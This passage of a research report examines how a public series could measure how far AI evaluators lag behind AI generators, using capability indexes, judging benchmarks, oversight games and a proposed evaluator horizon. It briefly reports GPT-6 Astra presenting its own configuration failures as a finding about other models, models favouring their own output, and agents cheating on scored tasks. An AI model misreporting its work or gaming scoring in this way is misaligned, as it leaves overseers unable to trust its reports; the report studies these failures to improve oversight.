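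A fit can also fail if too few models connect its parts. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Few results connect the private data to Epoch's, so the internal scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the web page *Epoch AI*.

### Would one scale hide weak evaluators?

The argument for a single scale is that most tests rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Its summary gives 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests across categories, but the methods note on the same page reverses these figures.

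Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. METR's results cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test would rank those two the same way. So 0.73 does not show that a model's skill at producing work reliably predicts its skill at judging it, especially among models released within a few months of each other.

Suppose Epoch added three tests of judging to 56 others, and a model performed at 160 on the 56 but only at 150 on the three. If the index were a simple average, the model would score 159.5, and the half-point loss would be too small to notice within an interval several points wide. Three tests among 59 would also have little influence on the real fit, although it is not a simple average.

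A weakness that all models share would be even harder to see. Suppose that every model's skill at judging, J, rises only half as fast as its general capability, so that J = a + C/2 for some constant a. Its score on a judging test would be:

σ(α(J − D)) = σ((α/2)(C − 2(D − a)))

The right-hand side is the index's formula with half the slope and a different difficulty, so the fit would be perfect. Judging would look like a test on which scores happen to rise slowly, and no one could tell from the capability numbers that evaluators were falling behind.

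A separate index for judging would not solve this if Epoch built it like its indexes for mathematics and software engineering. For those, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates only the models' capabilities. Epoch AI warns in *Domain-specific ECI* that the resulting values all rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show which field is progressing faster. A judging index could identify a model that judges badly for its general capability, or a sudden jump, but it could not measure a lag in judging that all models share.

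Human evaluators are harder still to fit on the scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. No single order of difficulty fits both people and models, because most people get nearly everything right on some abstract puzzles and do little better than chance on GPQA-type science questions, while many models do the opposite.

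The researchers predicted left-out scores much better with four scales than with one. But they had only 6% of the possible scores, and repeated runs gave different answers until they added assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and some forecasts of when AI would overtake those groups shifted by months or years as a result. People who judge AI work would probably need their own scale, and much more data than this.

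### A weighted average of chosen tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a simpler method. It chooses a small set of tests, runs them under the same conditions for every model and takes a weighted average. Its Intelligence Index has four categories worth 25% each. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for version 5.0.1:

| Test | Category | Weight | Scoring |
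|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | 15% | AI judges, with a checklist and paired comparisons |
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 5% | Program |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 5% | AI judge with a checklist |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 15% | Program and AI judge |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 10% | Program |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | 15% | Program |
| CritPt v2 | Science | 10% | Grading server |
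| AA-Omniscience | General | 15% | Accuracy and avoidance of false answers |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 10% | AI model that compares answers |

Readers can see why a score changed on the Artificial Analysis index. A 10-point gain on FrontierCode adds 1.5 points to the index, regardless of how other models score. With Epoch's index, the effect of the same gain depends on the whole dataset. But Artificial Analysis has to run every test itself, and it chooses the weights according to its own view of what matters.

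The weighted average also has no built-in way to connect one version to the next. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51 points, after Artificial Analysis had replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 with 60 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The nine-point difference reflects both better models and a different version of the index, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

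At least 45% of Artificial Analysis's current index depends partly on AI judges, and the index is an early example of how changing evaluators can affect a published series. In August 2026, the company upgraded its grading models and updated one of the tests. Scores rose slightly, which the company attributed to more robust grading.

Artificial Analysis splits the checklist grading for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects, among three models from different companies to reduce bias towards any one model family. It always gives the same check to the same judge so that results stay comparable. The three judges are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, all released between February and May 2026. While they remain in place, they will grade work from ever newer generators. Replacing them would reduce the judges' lag behind the generators but could shift the scores.

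AA-Briefcase gives each model an Elo rating, which rises with wins against other models and falls with losses. Adding a new model normally shifts the existing ratings. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it enters the Intelligence Index, so later additions do not change its score.

Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for fields such as law, finance and medicine. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases 30% of the Legal Index on legal knowledge, 25% on multi-step office work, 15% on reasoning and 15% on avoiding invented cases. The rest covers handling long documents and using software. The index gives no weight to finding mistakes in someone else's legal work.

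Analysts can use one index to check results from the other. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, tests several hypotheses using gaps in Epoch's index. Two of the results kept the same direction when Artificial Analysis' index replaced Epoch's, though this substitution was possible for only 55% of the papers.

### What a lag series could borrow

Epoch's index would give a lag series a long, dated record of generators to compare evaluators with. To avoid the hidden-weakness problem, the series would have to rate each evaluator by which generators' work it can judge reliably, and keep that scale separate from the evaluator's own ability to produce work.

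Suppose that in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 points, a group of evaluators could reliably judge work up to the level of GPT-5, at 150 points. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the evaluators would be 10 months behind. If the estimate of their level could be off by 3 points either way, their true level could be as low as o3's, from April 2025, or as high as Gemini 3 Pro's, from November 2025. The lag could then be anywhere from about 7 to 14 months, so a reported change of one or two months would mean very little.

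The slopes could help in choosing tests that last. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on Epoch's scale, but raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, the leading models would cross that range in two and a half years on WeirdML and in less than a year on ARC-AGI. Tests like WeirdML separate similar models less sharply, but a long series could use them to connect several generations of harder tests, though only if enough of the same evaluators took both the old and new tests.

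Publishing the underlying scores and logs, as Epoch does for many of its own runs, would let outsiders find grading mistakes and recalculate the lag with different choices. For each date, the host could also publish both the lag as first reported, frozen the way Artificial Analysis freezes its ratings, and the latest estimate from all the data. Readers could then see how much of an apparent change came from revisions to earlier estimates.

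## Annual and government trend reports

METR and Epoch AI each calculate a figure by a set method and repeat the calculation as new models come out. In most annual reports, editors instead choose a set of indicators and take most of the numbers from other organisations. This lets the reports cover far more than a measured series could, but they depend on other people's testing, and editors may change or drop an indicator between editions.

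The company a trend report names as the leader can depend on which ranking it uses. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) finds Anthropic ahead on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Google ahead on Arena, which ranks models by the answers people prefer.

### Stanford's AI Index

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published the ninth AI Index in April 2026. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists an 18-person steering committee, co-chaired by Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. Most of the other members are academics, but five have company affiliations (Anthropic, Google, Salesforce, AI21 Labs and JPMorgan Chase). The report compares models from Anthropic and Google, so some committee members have a stake in the results. Much of the data comes from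 outside suppliers, including Epoch AI, LinkedIn, GitHub and McKinsey. The 2026 edition was the first with separate chapters on science and medicine.

The performance figures come from existing benchmarks and from Arena. To put 11 tests on one chart, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the report, divides the best model's score each year by a human score on the same test. A value of 105% means the model scored 5% higher than people. On OSWorld, which tests whether AI agents can use a computer, the best model scored 66.3%, about 6 points below people, which would be roughly 92% on the chart. The rescaling makes different tests look comparable, but how meaningful 100% is depends on the human score used for each test.

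The editors acknowledge that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. They also report that between 2% and 42% of the questions in nine widely used tests are invalid. The chart behind this claim has an axis labelled "Precision@50", which usually means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If it means that here, the error rate across a whole test could be much lower than 42%. Compiling other people's results can easily introduce this kind of ambiguity, and readers then have to go back to the original study to resolve it.

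### An indicator discredited before publication

The first of the report's 15 main takeaways cites SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software problems, as a "key coding benchmark" on which performance rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year. OpenAI created this version of the test in 2024. But on 23 February 2026, about two months before the report came out, it stopped publishing its scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes this mainly to contamination and faulty scoring.

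The rescaling adds to the confusion because a reader who took the percentages for raw scores would think that models had solved almost every problem. The highest raw score at the time of OpenAI's announcement was 80.9%. If "nearly 100%" was based on that score, the human baseline was only slightly higher, and the earlier 60% was a raw score of about 49%.

Epoch AI could respond more easily because its hub is a website, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now has the label "Flawed" beside the test's name. An annual report can also correct its online copy, but by then other people have quoted the figure.

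OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which did not last long either. According to OpenAI, the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the company then audited that test too. A yearly report could easily include one score near the bottom of this range and the next near the top, with no scores in between to show when progress was fast or when the test began to lose its usefulness.

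### Grading last year's predictions

Nathan Benaich, who invests in AI companies, published the ninth State of AI Report on 8 October 2026. Each edition makes predictions about the coming year, and a later one grades them. Benaich cites past predictions that Nvidia would fail to buy the chip designer Arm, that transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) would lead in fields beyond language, and that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1.

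Few compilers let readers check their judgment this way. However, all three examples came true, and one can't estimate a success rate from successes alone. One would need every prediction, including the failures, and some idea of how likely each event seemed at the time. The same people also make and grade the predictions, which matters most when the wording is ambiguous.

The host of a lag series could copy the habit, with less room for argument about whether its forecasts came true. For example, it might forecast an 80% chance that the lag for unaided programmers will be between 9 and 14 months next June. The measurement that June would show whether the lag fell in that range. If far fewer than 80% of such forecasts came true over the years, readers would know that the host was overconfident.

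### What changed criteria did to the Transparency Index

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models, such as the data and computing power used in training. Each of its 100 indicators is worth one point. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe three editions:

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Indicators | Source of information |
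|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Original 100 | Researchers' search of public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same 100 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Revised 100 | Company reports for 7, researchers' search for 6 |

The average rose by 21 points between the first two editions, although both used the same indicators. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to this change of method. The reports were public, so the companies did disclose more, but partly because the researchers had asked.

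The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers revised the indicators for the first time and made several of them stricter. The four companies they scored for the first time received 32, 26, 14 and 14 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Excluding these four raises the 2025 average to about 49 and removes roughly half of the fall. This comparison is still imperfect, because the 2024 average includes five companies that the researchers did not score in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

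Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Finding out how much of the overall fall was real would require scoring the same companies at the same date under both the old and new indicators.

A lag series could have the same problem. If its third edition added medicine, where checking an answer may take months, the average lag could rise without any evaluator getting worse. The host could avoid this by also publishing an average for only the fields in the previous edition.

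### The UK institute's own tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, did most of the testing for its Frontier AI Trends Report itself. It had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The first edition came out in December 2025 and covered two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. AISI had apparently not released a second edition by early December 2026, but it had published several updates on individual trends.

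AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks quantities in quite different units:

| Quantity | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Success on software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on tests of skills needed for self-replication | 5% (2023) | 60% (2025) |
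| Score on biology questions, relative to PhD-level experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |

It also covers companies' safeguards, AI's effects on society, and the distance between open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones.

In one set of tests, AI systems wrote instructions for laboratory procedures, and an AI judge scored them from 1 to 10. AISI then tried some of the instructions in a real laboratory to check that the scores made sense. This was a small test of an evaluator against ground truth. Such tests are expensive because each check needs a laboratory and people who can work in it.

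AISI does its own testing, so it has more control than the editors of a compiled report, but outsiders can't easily repeat its work. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and it designed the report to describe general trends rather than compare named models.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is even closer to a lag series. It matches the newest open models with earlier closed models that performed about as well, then counts the months between their releases. The best open model tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short cybersecurity tasks. On long simulated attacks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

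Both sides of this comparison are generators, so the same tasks can measure them. Replacing the open models with evaluators would require a separate test of judging. But the example shows that a public body can already publish a lag in months, and that the lag can depend heavily on the type of task. AISI also used a fixed set of 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare the new results with older ones.

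*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems easier to oversee were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This is a close precedent because AISI tracks these properties from model to model in pre-release tests, and the report is about how well people and monitoring systems can catch bad behaviour. But it is not a lag series, because it tracks the conditions for good oversight rather than how many months evaluators are behind.

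### How often to publish

AISI's cybersecurity figures went out of date quickly. Its December 2025 report estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that the internal estimate was 4.7 months by February 2026. By the time of publication, two new models had substantially exceeded both trends. Someone planning with the December figure would have expected task length to grow 2.8-fold in a year, while the February figure implies 5.9-fold growth.

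The two estimates may differ partly because they could cover different periods. The February figure starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024, while the chart in the December report goes back to early 2023. A single model probably doesn't explain the difference, since leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The problem is worse with METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months. Task horizons grow by a factor of 2^(T/d) between editions, where T is the time between editions and d is the doubling time. For an annual report, that is 3.3 doublings, or about tenfold growth. If the data is already three months old when the report comes out, it will be 15 months old just before the next edition, and the horizon will have grown about 18-fold since the data was collected.

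The lag need not change nearly as much. If evaluators improve as quickly as generators, it stays the same however fast both are moving. If evaluators stop improving altogether, it grows by one month every month:

| Time between editions | Growth in task horizon | Rise in lag if evaluators stand still |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10-fold | 12 months |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 6 months |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 3 months |
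| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1 month |

Publishing more often helps only if the measurements are precise enough to show a change. Suppose each estimate of the lag could be off by three months either way. If the errors are independent, the difference between two estimates could be off by about 4.2 months (3 × √2). A quarterly series would then usually not show even a complete halt in evaluators' progress, but a half-yearly one probably would. An annual series would show it too, but perhaps a year late.

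Publishing the main figure every six months therefore seems a reasonable starting point. The host could add new generators to the record as companies release them and reserve the slower tests of human evaluators for the half-yearly editions. If a test turns out to be faulty, the host should attach a dated warning to the affected figures without waiting for the next edition.

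## Measuring evaluators and calculating the lag

A host could already use METR's or Epoch AI's records for the generators' half of a lag series. Nobody seems to publish a similar record for evaluators. Researchers have built many tests of judging since 2024, but most give a single score on a fixed set of items, which can't be compared directly with a task horizon.

### How tests of judging work

A typical item has a question and two answers, one better than the other. The evaluator picks an answer, and its score is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, so guessing gives 50%. A *judge model*, a language model that grades other models' outputs, names its choice. A reward model scores each answer separately, and the testers treat the higher-scoring answer as its choice.

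*RewardBench* (2024) used this format to test reward models on chat, reasoning and safety. Some of its 2,985 pairs set a correct program beside a buggy one. Seven months later, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used in training. The score had become misleading for the best evaluators, which matter most for a lag series.

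Many of RewardBench's pairs came from older collections of human preferences. *JudgeBench* (2024) instead used 350 pairs in which one answer was objectively correct, drawn from difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Judges evaluated each pair in both orders, because some judges favor whichever answer comes first. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of such tests, strong models like GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing, and reward models got 59–64% right.

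*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the questions in the first RewardBench with new, harder ones written by people. Models scored about 20 points lower on average, but their scores correlated well with how useful they were in practice. Most of the 1,865 items have one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25% on those.

The new format could explain much of the 20-point drop. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 90% of the time. To choose the best of four, it has to prefer the best answer to each of the other three. If those three comparisons were independent, it would succeed only 73% of the time (0.9³), even if the questions were no harder. In that case, a trend line joining the two tests would fall even though the judge's ability hadn't changed.

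Scores from the same test can also be hard to compare. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) left out the RewardBench 2 items that allow ties and set aside another 500 for improving the judges' instructions. It therefore scored judges on 1,263 items, about two-thirds of the original test.

### Recent tests of harder judgments

Many fields have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the final test kept only the 92 pairs on which they felt strongly confident. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, while other human researchers would agree on an estimated 77%.

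With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about plus or minus 10 points, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from close to chance to within 7 points of the human researchers' score. The human score is also probably higher than it would be for ordinary proposals, because Baig and colleagues looked for cases where people agree.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that has models judge the soundness of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a conference. The reviewers' scores serve as the correct verdicts, so a model that found a flaw the reviewers missed would be marked wrong.

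LMCA, a test from Redwood Research, covers arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models rate 1,461 arguments made against 560 short texts. Epoch AI reports each model's score as the correlation between its ratings and the experts', where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. A model that rated every argument two points too high could still score 1, so the correlation does not show whether it would accept bad work. The test also mostly measures agreement with one researcher, Emery Cooper. Anthropic notes that Cooper rated nearly all the arguments and that some had a second rating.

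How testers prepare a judge also affects its score. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that simple fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, made a model better at rating such arguments. Most of the improvement was in recognising poor critiques, many of them written by models. Fine-tuning also improved a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 14% on JudgeBench. A series that used only judges without fine-tuning would probably understate what AI evaluators can do.

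Each test would need something different before it could become part of a lag series:

| Test | What evaluators judge | Main obstacle to using it in a lag series |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs of answers | High scores stopped predicting good training results |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs of answers | No human working times for the problems |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 sets of answers | Scores do not continue those of the first version |
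| SoundnessBench | 1,099 research proposals | Reviewers' opinions stand in for ground truth |
| TASTE | 92 pairs of research proposals | Too few pairs to detect small changes |
| LMCA | 1,461 arguments | Correlation does not show how hard an argument a model can judge |

### Judgment in METR's and Epoch AI's work

METR's November 2026 update included two tasks that involve judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not find any of them useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than what the staff would find useful.

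The two grades are dated, which is unusual for results on judgment, but they have no unit, so nobody can say how many months of progress separate "clearly below" from "borderline above". Also, a model that designs an evaluation is generating, and METR's researchers are the evaluators. Only the task on philosophical arguments tests models as evaluators. Matt Putz, who worked on the update with Kinniment and colleagues, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

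Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A model with this bias would be a poor judge of work by its own developer's models, which may share its habits.

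An earlier round of the same project had found a model misjudging its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

The project could become a series, since Epoch has now published two rounds about three weeks apart. But its scores measure the quality of finished work. To score judging separately, Epoch would need many cases in which a model accepts or rejects work whose quality Epoch already knows. Hong and colleagues also removed a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it, which keeps the test difficult but makes the average score harder to compare over time.

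### Oversight as a contest

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat judging as a game between an overseer and a stronger system. Each player has an Elo rating for the game, as in chess, and the difference between the ratings gives the overseer's chance of winning. The researchers tested the approach on a version of Nim and then applied it to four other games: Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames.

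A player's rating in a game is flat while its general ability is too low for it to play sensibly, then rises linearly with that ability, and flattens again once the player has mastered the game. The slope can differ for each side.

Because the slopes differ, a lag series based on an index of general ability can miss a decline in the overseer's performance. Suppose an overseer and the system it watches start with equal ratings in a game. Both then gain 200 points of general ability, which adds 100 points to the overseer's rating and 200 to the system's. The overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 36%, even though it has kept pace in general ability.

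Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. This could make a large gap manageable, but an error at one step can affect all the later ones.

The paper's results describe how oversight varies with ability rather than with time, so they are not a series. A host could add dates by playing today's overseers against models from successive past years. The lag would be the time since the release of the newest model that the overseers still usually beat. But the host would need lasting access to the old models and would have to show that success in the games predicts success in judging ordinary work.

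### An evaluator horizon

METR's method could be adapted into a simpler way to measure evaluators on the same scale as generators. Researchers would collect equal numbers of right and wrong AI outputs on tasks with known human working times, then show them to an evaluator one at a time and ask whether each is right. The *evaluator horizon* is the task length at which 75% of the verdicts are correct. This definition is a proposal, as nobody has published an evaluator horizon yet.

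A suitable curve is METR's, squeezed into the range between guessing and perfection:

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(1 + (t/e)^β)

Here t is the task's length, e is the evaluator horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. For a hypothetical evaluator with a horizon of four hours and a β of 1, the formula predicts 90% accuracy on one-hour tasks, 75% on four-hour tasks and 60% on sixteen-hour tasks.

The 75% threshold is halfway between the 50% expected from guessing and 100%, just as METR's 50% threshold is halfway between failing every task and completing every one. There is also a more substantial reason for choosing it. Suppose an evaluator can judge only by doing the task itself and comparing answers. If it solves the task with probability p and guesses otherwise, its accuracy is:

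p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + p/2

When p is 50%, accuracy is 75%, so such an evaluator's horizon would equal its own task horizon. An evaluator whose horizon was longer than its task horizon could judge some work it could not do.

Accuracy of 75% is not very reliable, so a host may want to publish a stricter threshold as well. The hypothetical evaluator with a four-hour horizon would be 95% accurate only on tasks of about 27 minutes, a ninth of the length. If generators' horizons double every four months, moving from the 75% threshold to the 95% one would add nearly 13 months to the lag (4 × log₂ 9). The choice of threshold therefore greatly affects the size of the lag, but has much less effect on how the lag changes from year to year, as long as the steepness of the curve stays about the same.

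The outputs have to be an even mix of right and wrong because an evaluator could otherwise score well without reading anything. If 90% of the outputs were right, an evaluator that accepted everything would be 90% accurate. With an even mix, it would score 50%.

Testing an evaluator on an even mix of right and wrong outputs does not show how useful it is in practice. Suppose it accepts 75% of right outputs and rejects 75% of wrong ones, and a generator gets 900 of 1,000 tasks right. The evaluator will reject 225 right outputs and 75 wrong ones, so three-quarters of its rejections will be mistakes. It will accept 700 outputs, of which only 25 are wrong. The host should publish both error rates so that users can apply them to their own generator.

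Finding enough wrong outputs may take some effort. If β is 1, a generator whose horizon is four times the evaluator's fails one in five tasks at the evaluator's horizon, and one whose horizon is sixteen times as long fails only one in seventeen. The host could collect wrong outputs from weaker models with less effort, but their mistakes might be easier to spot, which would make the evaluator look better than it is.

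The evaluator also needs a time limit. With eight hours to judge an eight-hour task, a skilled person could just do the task. A limit of, say, a tenth of the task's length would test judging more directly. The task would still count as an eight-hour task, because its length is the time needed to do it, not to judge it.

### Why both horizons need the same tasks

A two-hour task in one field can be much harder for an AI system than a two-hour task in another. If the generators' horizon were measured on tidy programming tasks and the evaluators' on messy office work, the difference between the horizons would mostly reflect the difference in tasks.

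In Naam's comparison, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, or about five doublings. At one doubling every four months, a host that used the benchmark figure for generators and the internal one for evaluators would overstate the lag by about 20 months.

Testing both on the same tasks removes this problem. METR's tasks would be a good place to start because a program already scores each one. A host could save the outputs, hide the program's scores and ask evaluators to judge the outputs. The program's scoring mistakes would remain, including any undetected cheating by agents.

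Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing time horizons together with plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty for AI, especially for new tests. An evaluator horizon would need similar plots showing how well human time predicts the difficulty of judging. If evaluators' accuracy barely fell as tasks got longer, human working time would be the wrong scale for them, even if one could still fit a curve.

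### Two ways of counting the months

An invented example shows how to calculate the lag from the two horizons. Generators start with an 8-hour horizon that doubles every 4 months, and evaluators start with a 2-hour horizon that doubles every 6 months.

We can measure the lag backward, as the time since generators had the horizon evaluators have now, or forward, as the time until evaluators reach the horizon generators have now. If generators have an 8-hour horizon that doubles every 4 months, and evaluators have a 2-hour horizon that doubles every 6 months, the gap is two doublings. The lag is then 8 months measured backward and 12 months measured forward.

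A year later, the generators' horizon has doubled three times, to 64 hours, and the evaluators' horizon has doubled twice, to 8 hours. Generators had an 8-hour horizon at the start of the year, so the backward lag is now 12 months. Evaluators need three more doublings to reach 64 hours, at six months each, so the forward lag is 18 months.

| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Generator horizon | 8 hours | 64 hours |
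| Evaluator horizon | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Ratio | 4 | 8 |
| Backward lag | 8 months | 12 months |
| Forward lag | 12 months | 18 months |

For the general formula, let G and E be the two horizons today, and let a and b be the doubling times of generators and evaluators. If generators have grown steadily, their horizon B months ago was G/2^(B/a). The backward lag is the B that makes this equal to E:

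G/2^(B/a) = E, so B = a × log₂(G/E)

If evaluators go on growing steadily, their horizon F months from now will be E × 2^(F/b). The forward lag is the F that makes this equal to G:

E × 2^(F/b) = G, so F = b × log₂(G/E)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two horizons, which is 2 at the start and 3 a year later. Multiplying this number by 4 gives the backward lags of 8 and 12 months, and multiplying it by 6 gives the forward lags of 12 and 18 months.

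The formula also shows how fast the backward lag grows. Each month, generators complete 1/a doublings and evaluators complete 1/b, so B rises by 1 − a/b months. In the example, B grows by a third of a month each month, or four months a year. If evaluators doubled faster than generators, the lag would shrink.

Only the backward lag can be published without a forecast, because it compares the latest measurement of evaluators with generators' past results. The forward lag assumes that evaluators will keep doubling every 6 months. If their doubling time rose to 12 months after the second measurement, they would take 36 months instead of 18 to reach 64 hours. The backward lag at the second measurement would still be 12 months.

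The wait forecast by a forward lag can eventually be observed. At the start, the forecast was that evaluators would need 12 months to reach an 8-hour horizon, and they reached it a year later. The backward lag at that second date is the same 12-month wait. A host that publishes only backward lags therefore reports how long evaluators took to reach each level, but only after they have reached it.

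Epoch's researchers have already converted a difference in level into time this way. In the paper that introduced the index, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the leading models were improving by 0.55 units a year. Dividing the gap by the yearly improvement gives about four months. They concluded more cautiously that the leading companies were within a year of each other, and probably only a few months apart.

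The host could find the backward lag without the formula by looking up the release date of the first generator whose horizon reached the evaluators' current level. This works even if progress has been uneven, but the lag can jump when evaluators pass one model's level and the next model came out months later.

### How errors change the lag

An error in only one of the two horizons changes the lag. If the evaluators' true horizon at the start is 1 hour instead of 2, generators were at that level three doublings ago, and the lag is 12 months instead of 8. A twofold error always moves the backward lag by one generator doubling time, which is 4 months here. It moves the forward lag by 6 months.

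An error common to both horizons cancels out. If every task takes people half as long as the host thinks, the horizons at the start are 4 hours and 1 hour. Their ratio is still 4, so the lag is still 8 months.

Even an error in one horizon does little harm to the trend if the error stays the same. If the host always measures evaluators' horizons as twice their true length, it will report lags of 8 and 12 months when the true figures are 12 and 16, but the reported rise of four months is still correct. An error that changes over time does more harm because it looks like a change in the lag.

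Some errors could affect only generators. METR has to detect agents that cheat on its tasks, and in June METR (2026) reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its choices about detection. Like METR's 16-hour ceiling, an error in the newest model's horizon would have little effect on the backward lag until evaluators came close to that model's level.

Small samples also add error. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task lowers an evaluator's accuracy from 75% to 67%. With 100 independent verdicts on tasks near the evaluator horizon, the margin of error is about 8.5 points. That is roughly one doubling of task length, or 4 months of lag in either direction, which is as much as the lag rose over the whole year in the example. With 400 verdicts, the margin would be about 2 months.

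Measuring generators takes about a third as many results as measuring evaluators to the same precision, because generators' success rate falls more steeply, from 50% to 33%, when the task length doubles. The evaluator half of the series is therefore likely to need more data, much of which has to come from paid experts.

### When judging is easier than solving

One objection is that solving and judging are different skills, so comparing their horizons makes no sense. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other work, such as a plausible argument with a hidden mistake, is harder to judge than to produce.

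The lag measures how old the generators are whose hardest tasks today's evaluators can still judge. This measure doesn't require generation and evaluation to be equally hard. The lag will differ from field to field, partly because checking is naturally easier in some fields, so a longer lag in law than in programming would not necessarily mean that legal evaluators were doing a worse job. Changes within each field would be more informative than differences between fields.

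Where judging is much easier than generating, evaluators could be ahead of generators. If the evaluators' horizon were twice as long as the generators', the formula would give a backward lag of −4 months. But no generator has yet reached the evaluators' level, so there is no past date to count from. The host could report that evaluators are ahead and publish the ratio of the two horizons without converting it into months.

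An AI model's evaluator horizon can also be compared with its own task horizon. If a model has a task horizon of 8 hours but an evaluator horizon of only 3 hours, it judges worse than it would if it did the task itself and guessed the verdict whenever it failed. This could happen because the model prefers its own output or because it repeats the generator's mistakes. Including outputs from several developers' models would help distinguish these causes.

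### People with AI help

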